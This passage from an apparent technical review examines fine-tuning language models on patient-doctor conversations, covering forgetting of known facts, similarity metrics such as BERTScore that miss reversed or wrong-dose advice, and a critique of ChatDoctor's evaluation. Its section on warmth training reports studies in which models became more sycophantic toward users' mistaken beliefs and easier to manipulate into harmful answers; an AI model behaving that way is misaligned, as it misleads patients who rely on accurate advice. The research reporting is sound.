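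This study tested one model, with full fine-tuning and answers of a few words, but later work has extended it. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained newer open models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on other facts it already knew well peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown ones. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters ended up 11 to 12 points lower with the unknown facts than without them. Accuracy dropped more on facts that the models had known less reliably, by 18 to 21 points across the three models.

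To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the small model invented places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes. After 10,000 new places, accuracy on real places had fallen by 10.3 points with the realistic names and 2.1 with the codes. After a million, it had fallen by 39 points with the names and at most 4 with the codes. This suggests that new facts interfere with old facts that are represented similarly, and that the model isn't simply running out of capacity. Medicine may be especially prone to this interference because many drugs have similar names and uses, but the experiment didn't test this.

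Kaplan and colleagues also tested ways to reduce the loss of accuracy on old facts. In self-distillation, developers save a copy of the model after one epoch and penalise the model when its later predictions differ from the copy's. With this method, the model learned 93% of the new facts and lost only about two percentage points of accuracy on the old ones. LoRA helped much less. At its best setting, it kept accuracy on old facts at 83%, compared with 78% for full fine-tuning and 91% for self-distillation.

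Developers who don't want to add facts can train only the attention layers, the parts of the model that relate tokens to each other. In the small model, this taught the question-and-answer format but only 1% of the new facts, and accuracy on old facts stayed at 93%. However, according to an appendix to the paper, training a single component of the attention block prevented forgetting, but training the whole block did not. Developers who use this method should therefore test it on their own model.

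The same problem was milder with more ordinary training data. Standard fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and replies, reduced accuracy on known facts by 7.4 points from its peak. Self-distillation limited the drop to 1.7 points and attention-only training to 0.9. But neither method corrects the base model's errors, and self-distillation could make outdated medical advice harder to replace.

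Fine-tuning for only a few epochs can still damage what a model already knows, although Gekhman and colleagues' result might suggest that such a short run is safe. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report experiments that normally lasted three epochs. They invented people with four attributes each, such as a university and a subject of study, taught a model about some of them, and then fine-tuned it on a mixture of known and new people. When every training example of one attribute was new, the model's accuracy on that attribute for people it already knew fell by more than half. Even a small number of new facts did serious harm if the training data had no familiar facts of the same kind. Adding a little known material near the end of training repaired much of the damage.

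In a medical collection, the equivalent might be a rare disease for which every treatment in the replies is new to the model. The model could then become unreliable on treatments it used to know, even if the overall share of new facts is low. Mixing in familiar examples of the same kind is an easy precaution, though nobody in these studies tried it on consultations.

### When a warmer style makes answers less accurate

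Fine-tuning meant only to change a model's tone can also make its answers less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o write warmer versions of 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations. The instructions, which appear in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to preserve all factual details while adding empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings. The researchers fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, four of them with LoRA at rank 8. Warmth rose steeply for two epochs and then levelled off, so they tested the models after the second epoch.

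All five models made more errors after fine-tuning. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the error rate rose by an average of 8.6 percentage points. It rose by 8.4 points on a test of common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages. The gap between the original and fine-tuned models widened when the researchers added a personal remark to the question, reaching 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 when the user stated a wrong belief. Patients' messages often contain both, as when a frightened person hopes that a chest pain is only indigestion.

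Several checks suggest that the warmth itself caused the increase in errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, and these cold models performed about as well as the originals or better. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Instructing a model to be warm, without training, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

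Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics. They seem to have kept their knowledge but used it less in conversation. Using LoRA didn't prevent this kind of damage, which a builder could miss by checking a medical model only with multiple-choice questions.

The rewritten replies may have differed from the originals in more than tone. Ibrahim and colleagues compared only 50 of them with the originals, and adding reassurance could easily soften a correction without changing any stated fact. The doctors' replies in consultation datasets also differ from GPT-4o's warm rewrites, and many are brisk. But those that open with "don't worry" combine courtesy and reassurance in much the same way, so the finding is a good reason to test a medical model with anxious and mistaken patients.

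A follow-up study suggests that better training data can reduce at least some of the harm. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training also made models easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers, although Ibrahim and colleagues had found no such weakening on a standard test of harmful requests. When Cheung and Yang rewrote the users' messages to be less agreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies, the models became more resistant to manipulation. It is still unknown whether the same approach would protect medical accuracy, which they did not measure. For a medical chatbot, the natural equivalent would be training examples in which a doctor kindly tells a patient that they are mistaken.

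### Does fine-tuning teach only style?

Many developers believe that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining and that fine-tuning only teaches it how to talk to users. Gekhman and colleagues trace this idea to a 2023 paper describing a competitive assistant built with just 1,000 well-chosen examples. Much of the evidence fits this view. Gudibande and colleagues' models learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge, Gekhman and colleagues' model learned new facts slowly, and Kaplan and colleagues could teach a format while adding almost no facts.

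Fine-tuning can change how much of its knowledge a model uses, as well as the format of its answers. Gekhman and colleagues compared training on facts the model always got right with training on facts it got right only some of the time. Training on the less certain facts gave 69.9% accuracy on other facts of that kind, compared with 60.1% for training on the facts it always got right. The choice of facts should have made no difference if fine-tuning changed only format, so that claim is wrong as a general rule.

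Fine-tuning can also improve a skill. In Biderman and colleagues' experiments, it made Llama-2-7B much better at school mathematics, raising its score on a standard test to about 64%. The training problems were variations on problems from the same source as the test, with answers worked out step by step. Patient-doctor conversations rarely offer either advantage, and the replies often leave out the reasoning.

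New facts can even carry over to cases outside the training data. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) taught models arbitrary links between places and animals without telling them the rule. For example, every place in Europe might go with "crab" and every place in Asia with "zebra". The researchers then asked about places they had left out of training, to test whether a model that had learned that Paris goes with "crab" would say the same of Munich.

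How well the new links carried over depended on how the model already stored the underlying fact, in this case the continent. Mehri and Schütze tested 11 models and 70 kinds of fact, and measured how well a simple linear classifier could read each fact from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. This measure correlated with how well the new links carried over, at 0.87 to 0.92 within each model. It predicted this better than whether the model could produce the original fact when prompted.

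Something similar might happen in medicine. If a base model already groups ibuprofen with naproxen and other anti-inflammatory drugs in this readable way, training it on a few replies that warn about stomach bleeding with ibuprofen could lead it to give the same warning about naproxen. If it doesn't group them this way, it may learn the warning only for ibuprofen. The experiment used single-word answers and 20 epochs of full fine-tuning, so this is only a hypothesis about medical models.

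A model that lacks medical knowledge is least likely to benefit from training on patient-doctor conversations. After a short training run, it will probably write like a doctor but have much the same gaps in its knowledge as before. Because the example replies name a diagnosis and a treatment, it will tend to do the same, even when it has no basis for doing so. A longer run can teach it the facts in the replies, but it may lose some of what it already knew, and it will still lack facts about conditions the replies don't cover.

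Choosing a base model with more medical knowledge is the more promising remedy. Retrieval can supply missing facts when the model answers, and some training objectives reward correct advice rather than similarity to a doctor's wording. If the conversations are still useful for their style, attention-only training or self-distillation may help preserve the model's existing knowledge.

Before training, builders can test whether the base model can already supply the medical facts in the conversations. For the Alpaca data, Kaplan and colleagues used a language model to pick out the training examples that contained facts and turn those facts into short questions, then asked the base model those questions many times. A builder could do the same with the drugs, doses and warning signs in a sample of doctors' replies, with a clinician checking that the facts are true. If the base model answers most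 of the questions correctly, the conversations mainly have to teach it when and how to use those facts. If it gets most of them wrong, more conversations of the same kind are unlikely to make it a safe source of advice.

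## How similarity scores are computed and which clinical errors they miss

The quickest way to score a trained model is to have a program compare its replies with the doctors' reference replies. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022) had five clinicians check 285 notes from mock consultations, most of them written by software, and each clinician needed about 30 hours. A program can score that many texts in seconds. But a reply can share nearly all its wording with the doctor's and still give the opposite advice.

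### Counting shared words

The older scores count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Precision is the share of the reply's n-grams that occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the reply.

Suppose a doctor wrote "Stop taking the ibuprofen today" and a model wrote "Keep taking the ibuprofen today". Four of the five words match, and so do three of the four two-word sequences. Another model's reply, "Please don't use that painkiller any more", agrees with the doctor but shares no words with the doctor's sentence, so its precision and recall are both zero.

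BLEU, a score from machine translation, uses precision. It usually takes the geometric mean of the precisions for runs of one to four words and penalizes very short output. For "Keep taking the ibuprofen today", the four precisions are 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, which gives 0.67, although in practice BLEU pools the counts over a whole test set. ROUGE comes from research on summaries and usually uses recall. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. METEOR combines precision and recall for single words, and it also counts words with the same stem and synonyms from a list as matches. The correct reply about the painkiller would get some credit from METEOR only if the list linked "painkiller" with "ibuprofen".

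Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) give an example of this problem in *BERTScore*. When the reference is "people like foreign cars", BLEU and METEOR both give a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars". They designed BERTScore to give credit for similar meaning when the words differ.

### How BERTScore works

The program first runs both texts through a language model, such as BERT or the related RoBERTa, and takes a vector for each token from one of the model's inner layers. The vector is a long list of numbers that represents the token in its context, so "discharge" has different vectors in a sentence about leaving hospital and a sentence about a wound.

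Next, the program compares every token in the reply with every token in the reference, using cosine similarity:

similarity(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| × |y|)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The program then matches each token with the most similar token in the other text. This is called greedy matching because the program chooses each match regardless of the others, so several tokens can match the same one.

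Averaging the best similarities gives three scores:

- Recall (R) = the average, over all tokens in the reference, of each token's best similarity to a token in the reply
- Precision (P) = the average, over all tokens in the reply, of each token's best similarity to a token in the reference
- F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Recall falls when the reply has no close match for something in the reference, and precision falls when the reply adds something that has no close match there, which could be a hallucination or useful advice that the doctor left out. Most papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

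Developers can also give rare tokens more weight in these averages. A token's weight is the negative natural log of the share of reference texts that contain it. If 1% of the doctors' replies contain "ibuprofen" and 60% contain "not", "ibuprofen" gets a weight of 4.6 and "not" gets 0.5. Zhang and colleagues found that this weighting made little difference for translation but helped with image captions.

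Raw BERTScores can in theory range from −1 to 1, but in practice they fall in a narrow band near the top. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the geometry of the vectors may be responsible, since even unrelated tokens can have quite similar vectors. Greedy matching raises scores further because it pairs each token with the most similar one in the other text, and almost any two English texts share commas, articles and common verbs.

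To make the numbers easier to read, they made a million pairs of random sentences from the web, averaged the scores of these unrelated pairs, and called the result b. The rescaled score is

(score − b) / (1 − b)

so a typical unrelated pair gets about 0 and a perfect match gets 1. If b is 0.83, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.12 and a raw score of 0.88 becomes 0.29. The gap looks six times as large, but the order of the systems is the same and the score contains no new information. Without rescaling, a reader could easily take 0.85 to mean "85% right", when it may be only slightly better than the score for two unrelated sentences. Li and colleagues' comparison of ChatDoctor with ChatGPT rests on small differences between raw scores.

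The value of b depends on the language and on the model that supplies the vectors, so BERTScores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same settings. Many of these models also accept no more than 512 tokens, so safety-net advice at the end of a long reply may not count towards the score.

### What a wrong word does to the score

The similarities in this example are invented. A doctor writes, "It is not safe for you to keep taking ibuprofen every day while your stomach still burns like this." The sentence has 20 tokens if each word and the full stop count as one token. A model copies the sentence but writes "quite" instead of "not".

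The 19 copied tokens each match at 0.98. They fall slightly short of 1 because the changed word alters their context, and therefore their vectors. "Quite" has a best match of 0.85, and so does "not". Precision, recall and F1 are all

(19 × 0.98 + 0.85) / 20 = 0.97

Another model writes, "Please stop the daily tablets, because they are probably what is upsetting your stomach." This is correct but shares few words with the reference reply, and the best matches average 0.90 in both directions. The dangerous reply therefore scores 0.07 higher than the safe one.

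The result hardly depends on the similarity chosen for the reversed word. Even if that similarity were zero, the dangerous reply would score 0.93. The word lowers the score less in longer replies, by 0.0065 in a reply of 20 tokens and by 0.00065 in one of 200, although the patient may follow the same bad advice in both cases.

The table applies the same reasoning to other replies. The rescaled scores assume that b is 0.83.

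| Reply | Invented similarities | F1 | Rescaled F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the reference but gives the wrong dose | 19 tokens at 0.98, one at 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Copies the reference but reverses one word | 19 tokens at 0.98, one at 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Copies the reference but leaves out the warning | Precision 0.98, recall 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Correct paraphrase | Average 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
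| Different but valid plan | Average 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.24 |

All three faulty replies score higher than both good ones, and rescaling makes the gap look larger.

A wrong dose lowers the similarity score the least. "Take two tablets" and "take eight tablets" differ by one token, and the vectors for "two" and "eight" are likely to be close because numbers appear in similar contexts. Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, cite earlier findings that BERT represents numbers imprecisely and can be insensitive to negation.

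In the missing-warning example, the reference has 60 tokens, 15 of which tell the patient when to go to an emergency department. The reply copies the other 45. All of the reply's tokens have close matches, so precision stays at 0.98. The warning's 15 tokens match only loosely, at 0.85, so recall drops to 0.95 and F1 is 0.96. The omission does lower the score, but leaving out 15 tokens of greetings would lower it by the same amount. If the doctor had omitted the warning and the model had added it, precision and recall would swap and F1 would still be 0.96, so a model can lose points for giving safer advice than the doctor.

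A model might advise a patient to stop the ibuprofen and use heat and gentle movement for back pain, where the doctor had suggested paracetamol. A clinician might accept either plan, but the model's plan doesn't resemble the doctor's reply, which is the reference for the similarity score.

Giving more weight to rare words helps with some of these errors. A wrong drug name would lower the score more if the two drugs' vectors differ enough. But "not" and "stop" are common in doctors' replies, so a reversed instruction would usually lower the score even less than before. Giving more weight to medical terms has the same drawback. In *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation*, Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2023) tried a version of BERTScore that counts words with a medical meaning double. If four words in the ibuprofen sentence count double, the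 share of the total weight on "not" falls from 1/20 to 1/24.

Vague advice can also score too well. Sakib, Chisty and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, point out that "medication" and "acetaminophen 500 mg every 6 hours" may score as similar, though only the second tells the patient what to take. To catch this, they also check whether the medical terms in an answer match those in the reference. But their program doesn't count "heart attack" as a match for its synonym "myocardial infarction". The models they tested averaged only 6.2% on this measure, partly because of differences in wording, so the figure doesn't estimate how often the models were medically right.

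### Tests on texts with known errors

The best direct test of the effect of style comes from translation. Hanna and Bojar used German-to-English machine translations that contained errors. Each came with two correct versions, an independent human translation and a corrected copy of the machine's output that kept most of its wording. They used one correct version as the reference and checked whether the other got a higher BERTScore than the faulty translation.

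With the independent translation as the reference, BERTScore scored the correct text higher 97% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of error. With the corrected copy as the reference, the faulty text had the advantage of similar wording. BERTScore then scored the correct text higher only 44% to 50% of the time, no better than chance, for six of the seven types of error, including missing words and wrong word choices. For the seventh, words the machine had left untranslated, the rate was 73%. BLEU did much worse, with less than 13% in every category.

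Another of their comparisons shows how much style can affect the score. In essays by people learning English, sentences that still contained five errors had an average rescaled score of 0.81 when compared with their corrected versions. In the translation data, pairs of correct but differently worded translations averaged only 0.59. The sentences came from different collections, so the gap isn't an exact measure, but it is in the same direction as in the ibuprofen example.

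A medical fine-tune can create the same unfair comparison. The fine-tuned model has learned the wording of the doctors who wrote the references, while its base model has its own style. If the base model gives better advice in different words, the fine-tuned model may still get a higher BERTScore. Hanna and Bojar conclude that the score may be better suited to comparing very different systems than closely related ones. They tested single, non-medical sentences, so their percentages shouldn't be applied directly to doctors' replies.

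In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) tested the score on medical text with much larger errors. They had seven models write the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. In one condition, the models received the original abstracts of those earlier studies. In another, the researchers had reversed the factual claims in every abstract, and the models wrote coherent but false conclusions from them.

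| Evidence given to the models | Average BERTScore F1, lowest to highest model | Average LLM-judge score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| True abstracts | 0.835 to 0.855 | 2.55 to 3.16 |
| Reversed abstracts | 0.840 to 0.845 | 0.98 to 1.19 |

For five of the seven models, conclusions based on reversed evidence had slightly higher BERTScores than those based on true evidence. These differences are smaller than the margin of error, which suggests that BERTScore did not distinguish between the two. Models given no abstracts scored about the same, at 0.830 to 0.850. The false conclusions were about the right diseases and treatments and sounded like research papers, which was apparently enough for a high score.

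The LLM judges, language models that grade other models' answers, easily separated true from false. Ha and colleagues checked the judges against nine people with medical or biological training, none of them listed as a physician, and found correlations of 0.65 to 0.81. They didn't run this check on the conclusions from reversed evidence, but the human raters independently confirmed that BERTScore misses real differences in quality. On the five-point scale, the raters scored two models 0.7 and 1.0 points higher with true abstracts than with none, while BERTScore changed by no more than 0.005.

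The same narrow band appears in answers to medical questions. In *AfriMed-QA*, Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) tested about 30 models on questions from African medical schools, including multiple-choice and short-answer questions. They report that BERTScores for all the models fell between 0.86 and 0.89, but their table for the short answers shows 24 of 30 models in that range, after rounding, and the other six between 0.79 and 0.85.

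| Model | Correct on exam questions | BERTScore on short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 17% | 0.856 |
| JSL MedLlama 8B | 57% | 0.890 |
| Llama 3 70B | 74% | 0.795 |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 0.883 |

BERTScore differed by only 0.027 between the weakest and strongest models on the exam. JSL MedLlama, a small medical model, had the highest BERTScore, while Llama 3 70B, which did well on the exam, had one of the lowest. Choosing an option and writing an answer are different tasks, so the two rankings needn't agree exactly. But clinicians also rated some of the written answers without knowing where they came from. They rated Mistral 7B higher for correctness than JSL MedLlama (4.75 versus 4.59 out of 5), even though Mistral 7B had a lower BERTScore of about 0.87.

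A score with a wider range isn't necessarily better. Olatunji and colleagues note that their version of ROUGE spread the models out much more, from 0.009 to 0.276. But the lowest score was again Llama 3 70B's, and it probably reflects the length or format of the model's answers more than a lack of medical knowledge.

Similarity metrics can also give a good answer a low score. In *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2025) planted errors in clinical notes and asked models and two doctors to find and correct them. One reference correction gave the diagnosis as Bruton agammaglobulinemia, an inherited immune disorder. Several models wrote X-linked agammaglobulinemia, another name for the same disease, and the mismatch lowered their scores.

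Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified the faulty sentence, or recognised that there was none, in 66% of notes, more than any other model in the study. Yet its corrections had the lowest BERTScore, 0.10, partly because it added explanations that the references didn't have. The two doctors' corrections scored 0.47 and 0.73. The doctor with the lower score was better at telling whether a note contained an error (80% against 72%), but wrote longer corrections. The doctors also sometimes disagreed about the medicine, so style explains only part of the gap between their scores.

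### Where the scores follow human judgement

BERTScore is still useful for evaluating translations. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the output of 149 translation systems covering 14 language pairs, for which people had already rated the translations. For German into English, the correlation between each system's average BERTScore and its average human rating was 0.999, compared with 0.971 for BLEU. Agreement was weaker on individual sentences. BERTScore gave the translation people preferred a higher score about 78% of the time, and BLEU did so about 71% of the time.

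The results for image captions were more mixed. Across 12 systems, BERTScore's recall had a correlation of 0.89 with human judgements, or 0.92 with rare words weighted more heavily. But F1's correlation was only 0.32, and precision's was slightly negative. People apparently cared whether a caption mentioned the important things in the picture and didn't mind extra detail. If a paper reports only F1, the strong result for recall doesn't support its scores.

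Zhang and colleagues also tested pairs of sentences that use nearly the same words but may differ in meaning, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". Given a real paraphrase and a false one, BERTScore rated the real one higher about 69% of the time, compared with 53% for BLEU, which is barely above chance. BERTScore is clearly better, but it still gets nearly a third of these comparisons wrong.

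The evidence closest to medical advice comes from clinical notes. In a 2023 study, Ben Abacha and colleagues had medically trained annotators compare computer-written notes with reference notes. On three of the seven datasets, the annotators counted correct, invented and missing facts. On the other four, they marked wrong or missing phrases. The researchers then calculated how well 21 automatic scores tracked these counts.

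On 400 short summaries of doctor-patient dialogues, the best score was an average of three measures: BERTScore, ROUGE-1 recall and a comparison of the medical concepts in the two texts. Its correlation was 0.61 with overall factual accuracy and −0.71 with the rate of omissions. It therefore accounts for about half of the variation in omissions between summaries, which is useful for a program that needs no expert. For hallucinations, the strongest correlation among the 21 scores was only −0.46, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation.

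The summaries averaged 15 words and the references 36, which probably helps explain why omissions were easier to detect. When a summary leaves out half the facts, much of the reference has no counterpart and recall drops sharply. A single missing sentence in a long reply to a patient would lower recall much less. On a set of 54 longer notes, ROUGE did best on most of the measures, and the researchers warn that the scores behave very differently across types of note.

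Moramarco and colleagues found less support for BERTScore on their consultation notes. Levenshtein distance, which counts the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, was among the best of the 18 scores they tested. It did at least as well as BERTScore, although it ignores meaning. The number of sentences in a note had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the time clinicians needed to correct it, so a score has to exceed 0.41 to be more useful than counting sentences.

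### Why medical advice is harder to score

In translation, captioning and note writing, the source largely determines what the text should contain. Two good translations of a sentence will express the same facts, and two good notes on one consultation should record most of the same symptoms and drugs, so an output that has little in common with the reference probably contains an error. A patient's message determines much less of what a doctor's reply should contain. One doctor may name the most likely diagnosis while another asks three questions first, and both replies can be good even if they share few facts.

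BERTScore is better at detecting errors that affect many tokens. Weak translation systems and early note generators garbled sentences or left out whole facts, so their worse output had many tokens without a good match. In the notes that Moramarco and colleagues studied, clinicians found an average of 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions. A modern chatbot usually writes a fluent, relevant reply, but a wrong dose or one missing sentence may make its advice dangerous. Because BERTScore averages over tokens, such a small error may barely lower the score.

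Averaging over a large test set removes random noise but not a bias that affects every reply. The removal of noise explains why the correlations in translation are so much higher for whole systems than for single sentences. If fine-tuning makes all of a model's replies sound more like the reference doctors, each reply's score rises slightly because of style, and the average increase is as large over 10,000 replies as over ten. With enough replies, even a tiny gain becomes statistically significant, but a significance test can't show whether the gain came from style or from better medical content. Scores and expert ratings can even give opposite results, as they did for models trained on Vanderbilt's hospital messages.

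The reference may also be wrong or incomplete. In Moramarco and colleagues' study, clinicians checked notes by the consulting doctors and by a computer without knowing which was which. They found an average of 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions per doctor's note. Some of these weren't real errors. In one disputed note, a more senior reviewer found that the doctor had reasonably inferred conditions the patient hadn't named. In AfriMed-QA, clinicians rated human-written short answers 4.44 out of 5 for correctness, lower than most models' answers, and marked them down more for omissions. Similarity to the reference is the wrong goal when a model's answer is more complete.

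Adding references would raise the scores of different but valid plans, because BERTScore uses a reply's highest score against any single reference. The captioning test had about five references for each image, whereas medical collections usually have one per question. More references wouldn't lower the score of a reply that copies one doctor's answer but changes a word to its opposite.

### What the scores are still good for

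BERTScore and the word-overlap scores are reasonable measures of style match. A rise in these scores on new questions is good evidence that fine-tuning has made a model write more like the doctors in the data. The scores can also help a developer notice a badly failed training run, because a model that repeats itself, answers in the wrong language or stops after one sentence will usually score much lower than before.

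Reviewers can start with the low-scoring replies, because a low score may indicate an irrelevant answer or a large omission. They should also read a random sample of high-scoring replies, since replies with reversed instructions or wrong doses tend to score high.

A published BERTScore is much easier to interpret if the paper names the underlying model, reports precision and recall as well as F1, and specifies whether the scores are rescaled. Two comparison scores would help even more. The first comes from pairing each doctor's reply with another patient's question from the same test set. If these mismatched replies get 0.83 and the model gets 0.85, most of the model's score comes from sounding like a medical reply. The second comes from having another doctor answer the same questions, which gives a realistic upper limit for a model that doesn't imitate the first doctor's style.

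Developers can also test a score before they rely on it. They could take 50 reference replies that a clinician has checked and make three damaged copies of each, one with a reversed instruction, one with a wrong dose and one without the warning. The clinician would also write a new correct reply to each question, in different words from the reference. If the new replies don't usually score higher than the damaged copies, the score can't support a claim about medical accuracy on that kind of data.

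## The ChatDoctor result and a later test with its data

The best-known claim for fine-tuning on patient-doctor conversations is Li and colleagues' report that ChatDoctor outperformed ChatGPT on patients' questions from iCliniq, but they measured how closely the models' answers matched the iCliniq doctors' wording. They also published several replies in full, and in some of them ChatDoctor's advice is less safe than the doctor's.

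### How Li and colleagues built ChatDoctor

ChatDoctor's developers started with LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta had pretrained but not fine-tuned. They first trained it to respond to requests using Alpaca, Stanford University's collection of 52,000 instructions with answers by an OpenAI model. They then trained it on the 100,000 HealthCareMagic conversations for three epochs, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Their code updated the weights after every 192 conversations, or about 1,560 times. This took about three hours on six A100 graphics processors.

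The base model for the medical training is therefore LLaMA after the Alpaca stage, not the original LLaMA.

A copy of ChatDoctor's project instructions indexed by ecosyste.ms gives different training settings from the paper. Its example command for full fine-tuning runs for one epoch at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the paper's. With the batch size in that command, this comes to about 780 updates, half as many as in the paper. A model reproduced with these settings could behave much more like its base model than the published ChatDoctor does. The same page tells users not to apply the model to real clinical cases.

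### The comparison with ChatGPT

Li and colleagues gave both systems the iCliniq patients' questions and used BERTScore to compare the answers with the doctors' replies.

| BERTScore | ChatGPT | ChatDoctor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.8370 | 0.8444 | 0.0074 |
| Recall | 0.8445 | 0.8451 | 0.0006 |
| F1 | 0.8406 | 0.8446 | 0.0040 |

The reported p-value for F1 is 2.14 × 10⁻¹¹¹. This is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two systems had the same average score. Chance clearly doesn't explain the gap, but the p-value doesn't show that the gap is large.

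The standard deviation of individual replies' F1 scores is a better guide to the size of the gap between ChatDoctor and ChatGPT. It was about 0.014 for each system, so the gap of 0.0040 is about 0.28 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen ChatDoctor reply would score higher than a randomly chosen ChatGPT reply about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

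The p-value is tiny because the test set is large. In a simple test that treats the two sets of replies as independent, the test statistic is

t = d × √(n/2)

where d is the gap in standard deviations and n is the number of replies from each system. The same gap gives very different p-values as n grows.

| Questions | Approximate p-value for a gap of 0.28 standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.16 |
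| 100 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁹ |

A test that pairs the two replies to each question can give an even smaller p-value, as it does in the paper. The exact number of questions is uncertain. Li and colleagues describe a set of about 10,000 conversations, while Lavita's *Medical QA Datasets*, a collection on the website Hugging Face, lists a copy with about 7,320. Either number is large enough to make a very small difference statistically significant.

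Nearly all of the gap between ChatDoctor and ChatGPT comes from precision, which falls when a reply includes material that isn't in the doctor's reply. Recall is almost the same, so ChatDoctor covered the content of the doctors' replies only slightly better than ChatGPT did. ChatGPT probably added more material of its own, which may have included padding or hallucinations but also useful advice.

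ChatDoctor also had an advantage in style, because it had learned from doctors on a similar consultation website, while ChatGPT wrote in its own style. This difference alone could easily account for a gain of 0.0040, although some improvement in medical content is also possible.

Nobody in this comparison scored the replies for correctness, such as whether the diagnoses were plausible, the treatments safe and the warnings complete. The result therefore supports the claim that ChatDoctor's replies were slightly closer to the iCliniq doctors' replies, but it doesn't show which system gave better advice.

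### The missing base model

Li and colleagues' results table compares ChatDoctor only with ChatGPT, which differs from it in size, pretraining data and every later stage of training. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the doctors' conversations. To measure that effect, they needed to test the model they had after the Alpaca stage on the same questions.

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2023) provide the closest substitute in *AlpaCare*, where they compared their own medical model with several others, including ChatDoctor and Alpaca, which is LLaMA trained on the same 52,000 instructions. GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, judged answers to 1,000 of the iCliniq questions. For each question, it chose the better of two answers, one from the model under test and one from a stronger commercial model. It made each comparison twice, with the order reversed, because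 LLM judges can favour whichever answer comes first.

| Win rate on iCliniq questions | Alpaca | ChatDoctor |
|---|---|---|
| Against Text-davinci-003 | 38.8 | 25.4 |
| Against GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.4 | 16.7 |
| Against GPT-4 | 12.8 | 6.5 |
| Against Claude-2 | 15.6 | 9.3 |
| Average | 24.4 | 14.5 |
| Average with Claude-2 as the judge | 26.7 | 17.4 |

The judges preferred Alpaca's answers by about ten points, so training on the doctors' conversations seems to have made the model's answers less appealing to them. The ranking also conflicts with Li and colleagues' claim about ChatGPT. ChatDoctor had a slightly higher BERTScore than ChatGPT on iCliniq questions, but its win rate against GPT-3.5-turbo was only 16.7 when an LLM judged the answers.

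Neither judge measured medical accuracy. Language models often rate long, well-organised answers higher, which may have counted against ChatDoctor because it had learned to write like busy doctors. In one of the comparisons, GPT-3.5-turbo was judging its own answers, and Alpaca had learned from another OpenAI model. The result with Claude-2, made by Anthropic, makes a bias towards OpenAI's style a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a bias towards polished answers. No clinician in the study rated ChatDoctor's replies, and the two models' scores on medical exams were mostly close.

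Zhang and colleagues' other test had less clear results. It used 216 medical tasks written by clinicians, some from a patient's viewpoint and others from a student's or researcher's. The paper reports average win rates of 22.5 for Alpaca and 18.2 for ChatDoctor, but the four figures behind each average come to 20.7 for Alpaca and 21.9 for ChatDoctor, which puts ChatDoctor ahead. With Claude-2 as the judge, Alpaca led by less than two points. The evidence that the judges preferred the base model is therefore much stronger for the iCliniq questions than for medical tasks in general.

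The narrow training data may explain part of the loss. Zhang and colleagues measured how varied the instructions were in each medical model's dataset by counting the main verbs and their objects. ChatDoctor's data scored zero because every conversation had the same instruction. Such data doesn't train a model to adapt to different requests, such as for a short list or a plain-language summary. That could make its answers less helpful even if it kept all its medical knowledge.

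### What retrieval contributed

The doctors' conversations contributed little to some of ChatDoctor's most impressive answers. Li and colleagues also built a version they call autonomous ChatDoctor, which retrieves information from Wikipedia or a database of more than 700 diseases.

To search Wikipedia, the model is prompted to pick key terms from the patient's question. A search program then finds passages containing those terms and gives the model the top-ranked ones. The disease database is too long to read at once, so the model reads it in batches and selects the entries that might help. It then receives all the selected entries and writes its answer.

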